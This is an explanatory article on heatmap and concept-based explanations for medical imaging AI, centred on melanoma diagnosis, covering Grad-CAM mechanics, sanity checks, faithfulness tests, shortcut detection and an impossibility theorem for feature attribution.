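# Heatmaps and Concept-Based Explanations in Medical Imaging AI: Confirmation Bias, Guarantees and Clinical Use, with Dermatology as the Main Case

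## What are the two kinds of explanation, and how do dermatologists diagnose melanoma?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that read medical images can explain a diagnosis in two main ways. Some mark the parts of the image that influenced the result, and others name the clinical features they detected. Suppose a dermatologist photographs a suspicious mole and the software diagnoses melanoma. One system shows the photograph with a patch of warm colour over the lower left of the mole. Another shows the words "grey patterns" and "white lines". In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) used the lower-left patch to illustrate a problem, and built a system that explains its diagnoses in words like these.

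The coloured picture is a heatmap, or saliency map, which marks how strongly each region of the image influenced the model's output. The words are a concept-based explanation, which uses concepts instead of pixels. A concept is any feature that clinicians have a name for and can look for in an image. The heatmap shows which regions mattered but not why. The lower left of the mole may hold a grey area, a hair and a trace of ink, and the dermatologist has to guess which of them influenced the output. Chanda and colleagues call this missing step the interpretability gap. The words leave less to guess, provided that the system's score for "grey patterns" actually responds to grey patterns.

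### Melanoma, moles and the dermatoscope

Melanoma is a cancer of the melanocytes, the cells that give skin its pigment. A mole, or nevus (plural nevi), is a benign cluster of these cells. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Common Moles, Dysplastic Nevi, and Risk of Melanoma*, most adults have between 10 and 40 moles, usually round or oval and less than about 5 millimetres wide. Finding a melanoma among them early matters because survival falls sharply as the cancer spreads. US registry figures for 2016 to 2022, in SEER's *Statistics at a Glance*, put five-year relative survival (survival compared with that of similar people without the cancer) at 100% when the melanoma is confined to its original site, 76% when it has reached nearby lymph nodes and 34% when it has spread to distant organs. Missing a melanoma, which can be fatal, is therefore a more serious error than removing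 a harmless mole, which puts the patient through minor surgery and some worry.

Dermatologists therefore examine suspicious moles with a dermatoscope, a handheld device that lights and magnifies the skin. This examination, called dermoscopy, shows lines, dots and colours that the naked eye misses. A 2018 Cochrane review, *How accurate is dermoscopy compared to visual inspection of the skin*, pooled 26 studies of dermoscopy with the patient present and calculated what the results would mean for 1,000 suspicious lesions, 120 of them melanomas. For the same number of false alarms, clinicians would catch 91 of the melanomas by eye alone and 110 with the dermatoscope. Most of the studies were done in specialist referral settings, so the gain in general practice could differ.

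Early melanomas are hard to diagnose even under magnification. Neagu explains in *04 Melanoma* that the tumour is at first small and symmetric in shape and colour, and becomes asymmetric as it grows. Melanoma in situ, the stage before the tumour has grown down into the skin, usually lacks most of the features that distinguish melanoma. For *Dermoscopy of early melanomas*, Tognetti, Cartocci and colleagues (2021) assembled 268 early cases that most of a panel of four experts could not clearly tell from dysplastic nevi, which are benign moles of irregular appearance. They asked 106 experienced dermatologists which warning features they saw. The most frequent answer was an atypical pigment network, an uneven grid of dark lines, reported in 72% to 81% of readings depending on the part of the body. But Neagu notes that dysplastic nevi often show an atypical network too.

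### The seven-point checklist and its two vocabularies

Dermatologists have turned such features into scoring rules. One of the best known is the seven-point checklist, which dates from 1998 and supplied the feature labels for derm7pt, an image collection that developers use to train concept-based systems. De Rosa, Russo and colleagues report in *Seven Point Checklist* that the checklist's developers compared 117 melanomas with 225 atypical nevi and calculated an odds ratio for each feature, which is the odds of melanoma when the feature is present divided by the odds when it is absent. Features with an odds ratio above 5 became major criteria, worth two points each, and the rest became minor criteria, worth one point each. A lesion is suspicious if it scores three or more, so one major and one minor criterion are enough, as are three minor ones.

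| Criterion | Points | Appearance under the dermatoscope | Descriptive wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical pigment network | 2 (major) | Grid of lines, uneven in colour, thickness and spacing | Reticular lines, thick or varying in colour |
| Blue-white veil | 2 (major) | Irregular blue blotch under a whitish haze | Structureless zone, blue |
| Atypical vascular pattern | 2 (major) | Blood vessels of two or more types, or milky-red areas | Polymorphous vessels; structureless zone, pink |
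| Irregular streaks | 1 (minor) | Brown to black lines of uneven length at the edge | Radial lines |
| Irregular dots or globules | 1 (minor) | Round brown to black spots, uneven in size and distribution | Dots; small round or oval clods |
| Irregular blotches | 1 (minor) | Dark areas without structure, off centre or more than one | Structureless zone, brown or black |
| Regression structures | 1 (minor) | White scar-like areas or fine blue-grey specks | Structureless zone, white; grey dots |

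One of De Rosa and colleagues' example lesions has irregular brown globules at its edge (one point) and blue-whitish structures in its centre (two points). Its total of three just meets the threshold, and the laboratory confirmed a melanoma. Another lesion shows only regression structures, which score one point, but it was also a melanoma, still in situ. A later, simplified version of the checklist would have flagged it because any single criterion is enough, but this lower threshold also leads doctors to remove more harmless moles.

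On the original lesions the three-point rule caught 95% of the melanomas and cleared 75% of the nevi. Those figures probably flatter it somewhat, since the developers had derived the points from part of the same collection. Across the studies that Cochrane pooled, the use of a checklist made no detectable difference to accuracy, whereas the experience of the clinician did. Cochrane suggests that checklists may be of most use in training and for less expert observers. (A different seven-point checklist, which the review *Melanoma Skin Cancer* reprints, scores signs that need no dermatoscope, such as a change in size, bleeding or itch.)

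The table has its last column because dermatologists use two competing vocabularies. The metaphoric vocabulary names structures by what they resemble, such as a veil, a network or peppering. The descriptive vocabulary uses a few basic elements such as lines, dots and clods, plus a colour and an arrangement. "Grey patterns" and "white lines" are descriptive terms. According to dermoscopedia's *Dictionary of descriptive and metaphoric terminology (full text)*, the descriptive term for a blue-white veil is "structureless zone blue". The dermatologist Harald Kittler reports that a consensus conference of the International Dermoscopy Society accepted both vocabularies as suitable, but asked for a definition of every metaphoric term and discouraged new ones.

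Clinicians also often disagree about which features an image shows, even when they choose from the same list. Chanda and colleagues had clinicians pick features from a fixed list while diagnosing, then compared the choices of each pair who had seen the same image. On a scale from 0 (no feature in common) to 1 (identical choices), the average overlap was 0.28. Anyone who wants an AI system to explain its diagnoses in clinical features has to take this disagreement into account.

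### How a neural network turns an image into a diagnosis

A computer stores a photograph of a mole as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, giving the amounts of red, green and blue. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, contains 150,528 numbers. A neural network passes these through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products, applies a simple cut-off and passes the results to the next layer. Early layers tend to respond to edges and changes of colour, and later ones to combinations of these. The final layer produces a score, such as 0.82 for melanoma.

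In training, developers run thousands of labelled images through the network, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly to bring the scores closer to the correct labels. Because the images are labelled only "melanoma" or "nevus", and never "blue-white veil", nothing in training ties the network's internal features to words a dermatologist would use. ResNet50, the standard network on which Chanda and colleagues built their system, condenses each image into 2,048 numbers just before its final step. One of these numbers may rise with both blue areas and hairs, and the response to a blue-white veil may be spread over hundreds of them.

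Because training keeps whatever improves the score, a model can also learn shortcuts, which are features that go with the diagnosis in the training data but have no medical bearing on it. In skin images, Chanda and colleagues mention rulers and the marks that surgeons draw on the skin. In radiology, the review *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026) describes models that detected pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, by the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. Such a model performs well on test images from the same hospitals but fails on patients who still need a diagnosis, because they have no drain yet.

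### Post-hoc and built-in explanations, and whether to believe them

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure, applied after training, that does not change how the model decides. Most heatmaps are post-hoc. The best-known method, Grad-CAM, uses quantities inside the trained network to estimate which image regions contributed most to the score. A built-in explanation is part of how the model reaches its diagnosis. In a concept bottleneck model, for instance, the network first scores named concepts and then computes the diagnosis from those scores alone.

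The distinction between heatmaps and concepts is separate from the distinction between post-hoc and built-in explanations. TCAV, for example, is both concept-based and post-hoc, because it tests a finished network for its sensitivity to a named concept. Chanda and colleagues' system combines the types by inferring melanoma from the features it has detected and then using Grad-CAM to outline where each feature lies. In practice, most systems use post-hoc methods. Chanda and colleagues cite a 2022 review of explainable AI for dermoscopic images in which 27 of 29 studies used them. Convenience explains much of this, since common software libraries include post-hoc methods, and these methods don't need images on which experts have marked the features by hand.

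An explanation produced by a separate procedure can give a wrong account of the model. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model actually computed, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. For example, a model might learn to answer "melanoma" whenever a photograph contains ink, because surgeons sometimes draw ink marks beside melanomas. If a heatmap for such a photograph highlights the ink, it is faithful but looks implausible. One that highlights the darkest part of the tumour looks plausible, but it is unfaithful because the tumour played no part in the result.

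When a heatmap is implausible, anyone can see that something is wrong. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* considers a plausible but unfaithful heatmap arguably more worrying, because nobody can distinguish it by inspection from one that is both plausible and faithful. Only tests on the model itself can do that. A dermatologist's approval of a heatmap is therefore evidence only that the heatmap is plausible.

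### Confirmation bias, automation bias and over-reliance

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or interpret evidence in ways that support what one already believes. For example, a radiologist who suspects a lung tumour might receive two heatmaps of the same scan, made by different methods. One marks the suspected tumour and the other marks the edge of the image. She shows confirmation bias if she keeps the first and dismisses the second as a glitch, because the disagreement is a reason to doubt both.

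Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement, and it pulls a clinician away from a prior belief. For example, a dermatologist examines a mole, finds a single even pattern and none of the seven criteria, and judges it benign. The software then returns "melanoma", and he changes his diagnosis without finding anything new in the image. This is automation bias even if he was right to change it, because the output outweighed everything he had seen for himself.

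Over-reliance means following AI advice when the advice is wrong. For example, the software labels an early melanoma "nevus", and the dermatologist accepts the label and sends the patient home. The two biases are habits of thought, whereas over-reliance is an outcome that researchers can count, though they can't tell its cause from the count alone. The dermatologist may have deferred to the software, or she may have already thought the mole was benign and taken the label as confirmation.

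Another problem with counting agreement is that some of it would occur without the system's advice. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, clinicians agreed with 63% of the system's wrong diagnoses when they saw only the diagnosis and 67.9% when they also saw an explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. But a melanoma that looks like a mole can mislead the clinician and the system independently. To isolate the effect of the advice, researchers need to know what the same clinicians would have answered without it.

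### Reader studies and measures of accuracy

The usual method for this is the reader study, an experiment in which clinicians diagnose a fixed set of images under different conditions. In their reader study, Chanda and colleagues had clinicians work first without AI, then with the system's diagnosis, and then with the diagnosis and its explanation.

Researchers score the answers by sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that readers catch, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that they clear. Among Cochrane's 1,000 lesions, clinicians using a dermatoscope catch 110 of the 120 melanomas, a sensitivity of 92%. They clear 704 of the 880 other lesions, a specificity of 80%, and wrongly flag the remaining 176. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, here 86%. When clinicians examine the lesions by eye alone, sensitivity drops to 76% at the same specificity, and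 balanced accuracy drops to 78%.

The plain share of correct answers would mislead, because melanomas are the minority. A clinician who called all 1,000 lesions harmless would be right 880 times, or 88%, but would miss every melanoma. The clinicians with dermatoscopes would rank lower, with 814 correct answers, or 81%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging sensitivity and specificity. The first clinician's sensitivity is 0% and his specificity is 100%, so his balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as tossing a coin. However, balanced accuracy gives the missed melanoma rate and the false alarm rate equal weight, which few patients would.

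Reader studies in dermatology also use images instead of patients. Cochrane found diagnosis from images less accurate than diagnosis in person. At 80% specificity, dermoscopy had a sensitivity of 81% in the image studies and 92% in the in-person studies, although these were different studies of different lesions. Melanomas made up a median of 24% of lesions in the image studies and 12% in the in-person studies. Readers working from images have less information than they would in the clinic, and may rely on an AI system more or less than they would there.

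## How is a heatmap computed, and does it show what the model used?

Most heatmap methods estimate how much the score for a diagnosis would change if some part of the image, or some number inside the network, were slightly different. They differ in where they measure this change and how they turn the measurements into a picture. Grad-CAM heatmaps depend on what the network has learned, but they often miss the places that radiologists mark. Heatmaps in general have proved unreliable for detecting shortcuts and wrong diagnoses.

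### The gradient map and its refinements

The simplest heatmap is the gradient map. Let S be the melanoma score and x₁ the value of one pixel. The gradient of S with respect to x₁ is the rate at which S rises as x₁ increases while every other pixel stays the same. A computer can find the gradients for all the pixels in one pass by working backwards from the score, layer by layer, and multiplying the rates of change along the way. The map then colours each pixel according to the size of its gradient.

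*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) illustrates gradient maps with a model that has only two inputs and the score S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradients are the weights. If the inputs are pixels, the score is for melanoma and the weights are 3 and −2, then raising the first pixel by one unit adds 3 to the score and raising the second by one unit subtracts 2. Many gradient maps drop the minus sign, so both pixels light up even though one counts for melanoma and the other against it. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques* lists this as a limitation of the method. The first pixel would also light up if its value were zero and it added nothing to the score, because a gradient measures the effect of changing a pixel, not its current contribution.

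The opposite error is also possible. Suppose a score rises with the amount of blue in a lesion until the blue reaches 1, then stays at 1. For a lesion with a blue value of 2, a small change in blue doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero. The blue area is therefore dark on the map, even though the whole score comes from it.

Integrated Gradients deals with this by starting from a baseline image, often a black one, and fading in the real image in small steps. It averages each pixel's gradient over the steps and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

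attribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − baselineᵢ) × average of ∂S/∂xᵢ along the path

In the blue example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5, and 0.5 × 2 gives 1, the full score. The attributions of all the pixels always add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score, a property called completeness.

SmoothGrad addresses the grainy look of gradient maps by adding random noise to many copies of the image, computing a map for each copy and averaging the maps. Guided Backpropagation produces a crisper map by setting negative values to zero at the network's cut-offs during the backward pass.

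Occlusion needs no gradients. The software covers one patch of the image with a grey square, runs the network again, records how far the score falls and moves to the next patch. A 320 × 320 pixel image divided into 40 × 40 pixel patches takes 64 runs. Occlusion measures a real change in the score, but a mole with a grey square on it is unlike anything in the training data, so part of the fall may be caused by the square rather than by the loss of what it covers.

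### Grad-CAM, step by step

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method for convolutional networks, which include ResNet50. Such a network slides small filters across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly it responded at each place. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last layer of feature maps because its filters respond to complex features, such as parts of objects, and its maps still preserve position.

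Grad-CAM first computes the gradient of the class score y with respect to every number in every feature map. It averages these gradients over the Z cells of each map A, which gives the map a single weight α:

αₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j), summed over all cells (i, j)

It then adds up the maps, each multiplied by its weight, and replaces negative totals with zero:

heatmap(i, j) = max(0, Σ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j)), summed over all maps k

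In a small example, two feature maps each have a grid of four cells. Map 1 responds to blue areas and map 2 to a regular pigment network, which is typical of harmless moles. The gradients of the melanoma score are 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2 for map 1, so its weight is their average, 0.5. For map 2 they are −0.2, −0.6, −0.3 and −0.5, so its weight is −0.4.

| Grid cell | Map 1 (blue) | Map 2 (regular network) | 0.5 × map 1 − 0.4 × map 2 | Heatmap |
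|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Top right | 1 | 3 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −0.8 | 0 |

The heatmap is warm on the left, warmest at the top, and blank on the right. The regular network in the blank cells still lowered the melanoma score. Selvaraju and colleagues remove such negative values because they think these probably belong to other classes, and they found that the maps located objects less well without this step. Averaging the gradients also loses some detail. A later variant, HiResCAM, multiplies each response by its own gradient, which would give the two warm cells 3.0 and 1.2 instead of 1.6 and 1.0.

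Many networks, including ResNet50, end by averaging each feature map and adding up the averages with fixed weights. If the network in the example did this with weights of 0.5 and −0.4, the feature map averages of 1.75 and 1.5 would give a score of 0.275, which is also the average of the four weighted sums in the table (1.6, −0.7, 1.0 and −0.8). Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) point out in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* that for such networks the heatmap is an exact rearrangement of the class score. It is therefore faithful to the network's final step, but for the same reason it can't serve as independent evidence that the score is right.

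### What a warm patch means

The grid is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe. The software stretches it to the size of the image and fills the space between cells with blends of their values. Each cell is 16 pixels wide on a photograph 224 pixels wide, and about 143 pixels wide on a chest X-ray 2,000 pixels wide. The smooth contours of a Grad-CAM heatmap come from this stretching and don't follow the outlines of anything in the image. Each cell's value also depends on a larger part of the image than the square it covers, because every layer of the network combines information from neighbouring places.

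A warm patch means that features which raise the score on average responded strongly in that area. It does not show which features they were, a limitation known as the interpretability gap, and the diagnosis would not necessarily change if the area looked normal. Colours are also not comparable between patients, because software usually rescales each map so that its highest value gets the warmest colour. A melanoma score of 0.51 can therefore come with as red a patch as a score of 0.99.

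*Med-CAM* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that the areas Grad-CAM highlights on skin images often break into separate blobs and spread over healthy skin, fine hairs and lighting artefacts. It treats this as a defect of Grad-CAM, but a faithful heatmap would also highlight hairs or lighting if the network relied on them.

### Scrambling the network

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed that any heatmap method should, at minimum, give a different output when what the network has learned is destroyed. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a network trained on everyday photographs, with random numbers, starting from the layer nearest the output and working back to the first. After each step, they recomputed the heatmaps and measured how similar the new ones were to the originals. They repeated the test with smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of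 clothing.

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network was randomised. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM, stayed almost the same even when the whole network was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without any training. The signed values in Integrated Gradients maps lost their correlation with the original almost at once, but the shape of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation.

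In a companion experiment, the researchers shuffled the training labels so the networks could only memorise wrong answers. These networks reached over 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, and a viewer could have mistaken the map for a sensible explanation.

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) applied the weight test to chest X-rays in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They trained networks to detect pneumothorax and pneumonia and tested eight heatmap methods. A method passed if its maps from a fully randomised network resembled those from the trained network no more than the maps of two different patients resemble each other. Five methods failed for pneumothorax and two for pneumonia. The table compares some of their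 results with those from 2018.

| Method | Everyday photographs, 2018 | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Integrated Gradients | Mixed | Fail | Fail |
| Grad-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Guided Backpropagation | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Guided Backpropagation failed in one study and passed in the other, perhaps partly because the studies used different pass marks. Another possible reason is that the choice of task distorts the test, as Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a trained network should respond to it and a random network may too. Similar maps from the two networks therefore don't prove that the maps don't depend on the network.

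Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which a random network and a trained one should give different maps. In one task, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation marked the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the random one, so it passed the test. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a heatmap should depend on the model, but suspect that this requirement is too weak to separate good methods from bad.

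Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raise two further objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They prove that the usual similarity measure gives random noise the best result, because two noisy maps hardly resemble each other. This favours methods that produce grainy heatmaps. They also show that randomising only the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the upper layers cannot use it, and a faithful heatmap should leave the grass dark before and after randomisation.

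This second objection is weaker when every layer is random, so it does not fully explain the 2018 result for Guided Backpropagation. But when Binder and colleagues covered image regions in the order given by each heatmap, Guided Backpropagation predicted the changes in the network's output better than gradient maps and Integrated Gradients did. The randomisation test had ranked it below both.

Grad-CAM's sensitivity to a model's weights has held up on newer networks. When Chapagai and colleagues randomised only the final layer of two chest X-ray models, the new maps had almost no correlation with the old ones (0.03 and −0.13). Grad-CAM therefore does not merely outline shapes in the image, but a map can depend on the weights and still mark the wrong regions.

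### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' outlines

Arun and colleagues also scored how well the heatmaps matched abnormalities that experts had outlined, with 1 meaning that a map marked the whole abnormality and nothing else. For pneumothorax, the eight heatmap methods scored between 0.024 and 0.224, while a network trained to draw outlines scored 0.404. For pneumonia, they scored between 0.160 and 0.519, while a network trained to draw boxes scored 0.596.

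The researchers also tested a cruder baseline. They averaged all the expert outlines from their training and validation images and used this one fixed shape for every patient. It scored 0.142 for pneumothorax and 0.465 for pneumonia without using the patient's own X-ray. Only XRAI, which adds up Integrated Gradients over regions of the image, did significantly better. But XRAI had failed the randomisation test on both diseases, so part of its success may come from how it divides up the image rather than from the network.

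The maps were not very repeatable either. When Arun and colleagues trained the same network twice for pneumothorax, the similarity between the two sets of heatmaps ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad to 0.643 for XRAI, where 1 means identical. Two outlining networks agreed at 0.976. The low similarity is a weaker objection to the heatmaps, because two equally accurate networks may rely on different evidence, and faithful maps would then differ.

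The most detailed comparison with radiologists comes from a group at Stanford University, who released part of their data as CheXlocalize. They tested seven methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, on ten findings in 668 chest X-rays. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others marked the same findings independently, which showed how well radiologists agree. The researchers calculated the hit rate, the share of cases in which the brightest point of the heatmap (or the point a radiologist chose) fell inside the reference outline.

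Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven, but its hit rate was on average 29% below that of the radiologists. It did worst on small and irregular abnormalities, as one would expect from a coarse grid, and its hit rate for lung lesions was 66% below theirs. The network detected support devices such as tubes and pacemakers very accurately, ranking an X-ray with a device above one without in about 97% of pairs, yet the heatmap's brightest point fell on a device only 36% of the time. When scored by overlap of area instead of hit rate, Grad-CAM beat the radiologists on two diffuse findings, atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid).

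In 2026, Chapagai and colleagues used the same benchmark with a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, and a vision transformer, a newer type of network that cuts the image into patches and repeatedly exchanges information between them. Grad-CAM's brightest point hit the target in 57.5% of cases for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer, while the radiologists hit it in 88.8%. Grad-CAM can do even worse on three-dimensional scans. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps from a 3D version of ResNet without knowing which model had produced them. He found that 37 marked the right slice of the scan and none marked the core of the lesion.

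However, poor overlap can be the fault of either the model or the heatmap. The model is at fault if it detects pneumothorax by the chest drain. A faithful heatmap will then mark the drain, most of which lies outside the radiologist's outline. If instead the model uses the right region and the heatmap marks another, a developer who trusted the heatmap would discard a sound model. Both cases produce the same low score, and the Stanford group conclude that their results cannot distinguish between them.

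Good overlap is equally ambiguous. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) notes that a heatmap can fall on the right anatomy for the wrong reason. The reference boxes are also imperfect. In one public collection, a single radiologist drew each of the 984 boxes after seeing the name of the finding. These benchmarks therefore measure whether a heatmap can point to disease, which is useful, but not whether it is faithful to the model.

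### Deleting the highlighted regions

A deletion test checks faithfulness more directly by removing patches of the image, starting with the brightest on the heatmap, and measuring the network's confidence after each removal. If the network relied on the brightest patches, its confidence should fall quickly, and its average confidence over the whole process should be low. Removing patches in random order gives a baseline.

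Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) applied this to breast MRI in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, using seven heatmap methods and a vision transformer. When they removed patches by leaving them out of the transformer's calculations, average confidence was 0.336 for Grad-CAM and 0.512 for random order. When they painted the patches black, the figures were 0.347 and 0.355, a gap too small to mean much. The black patches probably disturbed the network so badly that the order hardly mattered. How informative a heatmap appears can therefore depend heavily on how the patches are removed.

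The heatmaps' appearance was a poor guide to the methods' deletion scores. In a malignant case that Poolpol and colleagues show, the class-specific methods all highlighted the tumour, but their deletion scores across the test set ranged from 0.336 to about 0.447. The model chose correctly among three classes in only 57% of cases, so the ranking of methods may not hold for stronger models.

Other recent tests of Grad-CAM on transformers have given conflicting results. *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) compared two heatmap methods on blood cells and breast ultrasound and found that Grad-CAM was the more faithful of the two when the transformer had been pretrained with a method called DINO. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) found the opposite on a small transformer for industrial images. Grad-CAM's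 deletion score, where lower is better, was 0.492, no better than the random baseline of 0.480. Attention rollout, which traces the flow of information between patches through all the layers, scored 0.221.

*TransUNet-GradCAM* (2025) compared Grad-CAM with attention rollout on images of foot ulcers. Grad-CAM's maps were closer to the wound on two of three measures, but attention rollout was slightly more faithful in a deletion and insertion test on 200 images. A doctor choosing by eye would probably have preferred the less faithful map. The studies used different networks, images and ways of removing patches, so none of them supports a general conclusion about Grad-CAM for transformers, and developers need to run a deletion and insertion test on their own system.

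### Can a heatmap warn of a wrong diagnosis?

Heatmaps might still be useful to hospitals if they tended to look odd when the diagnosis was wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested this in a 2026 study. They trained two models on X-rays from one American hospital, then evaluated 303,768 decisions per model across that hospital, a second American hospital and two hospitals in Vietnam. Between 47% and 66% of the models' positive findings were wrong, so a warning would have been valuable.

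They scored each heatmap by dividing the chest region's share of the heat by its share of the image. If the region fills 60% of the image and holds 90% of the heat, the score is 1.5, while evenly spread heat scores 1. They then checked how often a correct finding scored higher than a wrong one, where chance would give 50%. For the convolutional network at the training hospital, this happened 48% of the time. A much simpler signal, the distance between the model's output and its decision threshold, reached 65%. Adding the heatmap score to an error detector based on the model's confidence never improved it by more than about one percentage point.

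In Vietnam, the convolutional network's heatmap score gave some information about errors (62%), though less than the simple distance (69%). But the relationship had reversed. At the training hospital, heatmaps concentrated on the chest went with slightly more errors after adjusting for confidence, while in Vietnam they went with fewer. As a result, including the heatmap in an error detector tuned at the training hospital made the detector worse in Vietnam. The measure is crude, because heat can fall inside the chest but far from the disease, and a radiologist would judge the location more precisely. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that a plausible heatmap indicates a correct diagnosis.

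### Looking for shortcuts

Developers also use heatmaps to find shortcuts before a model reaches patients. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether this works by planting shortcuts in X-rays of hands (used to estimate bone age), X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class. They kept only models that had learned the shortcut, meaning that adding it to an image of another class switched the model's answer more than 85% of the time. They also trained normal models for comparison, whose answers switched less than 10% of the time.

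The tests covered gradient maps, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, but not Grad-CAM. When a hand X-ray contained the tag and the model relied on it, the heatmaps marked the tag fairly well, scoring 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag. However, heatmaps of normal models, which did not use the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61 on the same images. A bright tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, which has no distinct shape to highlight.

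A shortcut that nobody suspects is harder to detect, because the developer may then look only at images without it. On those images, three of the four methods gave noticeably different maps for the two kinds of model, with similarities of 0.35 to 0.39. But a developer would have no reason to read such a difference as a warning, because a map cannot highlight a tag that isn't there, and Arun and colleagues found comparable differences between two models trained on the same data.

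Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. Without a hint about shortcuts, people who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the defective model a median rating of 3, while those who saw no explanation gave it 4. When the researchers warned participants about possible shortcuts, the SmoothGrad group's median was still 3. Only participants who saw TCAV, the concept-based method, clearly rejected the defective model, with a median of 2. The participants were not clinicians and the task was not medical, but they had to judge whether a model was fit for use, which developers hope heatmaps will help them do.

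*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some post-hoc explanations may effectively detect unknown shortcuts. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trace a prediction back to specific regions of specific training images. They report that this exposed shortcuts based on small patches that conventional heatmaps missed.

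*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes earlier work in which the same group compared heatmaps for Alzheimer's disease with heatmaps for sex and race. The alignment between them showed that MRI models were using demographic shortcuts, even where the cues were not visually meaningful. The researchers had a specific suspicion and compared maps systematically, which fits the advice of Adebayo and colleagues to choose images that contain the suspected shortcut and compute the heatmap for the class associated with it.

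### An impossibility theorem

Some of these failures have a mathematical explanation. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider a person who wants to know how a model behaves near a particular case, such as whether the melanoma score would rise, fall or stay the same if a certain area were bluer. The person sees only the attributions and must choose between two possible behaviours.

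The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the case's score and the baseline's. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

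For any such method, and any rule for drawing a conclusion from its attributions, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity and specificity here describe a person's conclusions about the model, not about patients. Sensitivity is how often the person recognises a particular model behaviour when it is present, and specificity is how often they correctly rule it out when it is absent. If one is guaranteed to be 90%, the highest rate that can be guaranteed for the other is 10%. The guaranteed balanced accuracy, which is the average of the two, is therefore at most 50%, or chance level.

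An example with a single input, the amount of blue, shows why. The baseline is 0 and the patient's lesion has a value of 0.6. Three models all give a score of 0.2 at the baseline and 0.7 for the patient, so completeness requires an attribution of 0.5 in each. But at 0.6, the score is rising with the amount of blue in the first model, falling in the second and flat in the third. No rule that uses only this attribution can distinguish the three models. Linearity allows the same construction for images with many pixels.

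The proof makes two main assumptions. The first is that the baseline includes values outside the small range around the case in question, which a black image normally does. The second is that the type of model is flexible enough to behave one way near the case and another way further off, as neural networks of reasonable size are. The result concerns the worst case among all models that fit the description, so it does not mean that every attribution misleads. It might not apply if the developer knew more about the model, for example that it was linear.

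Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether real networks come close to the worst case. They trained networks on three standard image collections and tried to infer the effect of changing single pixels. Integrated Gradients and SHAP did little better than guessing. So did gradient maps, SmoothGrad and LIME (a method that fits a simple model around each case), although the theorem does not cover these three. The researchers did not test Grad-CAM, and the theorem does not apply to it because removing negative values breaks completeness, so the evidence against it comes from other experiments.

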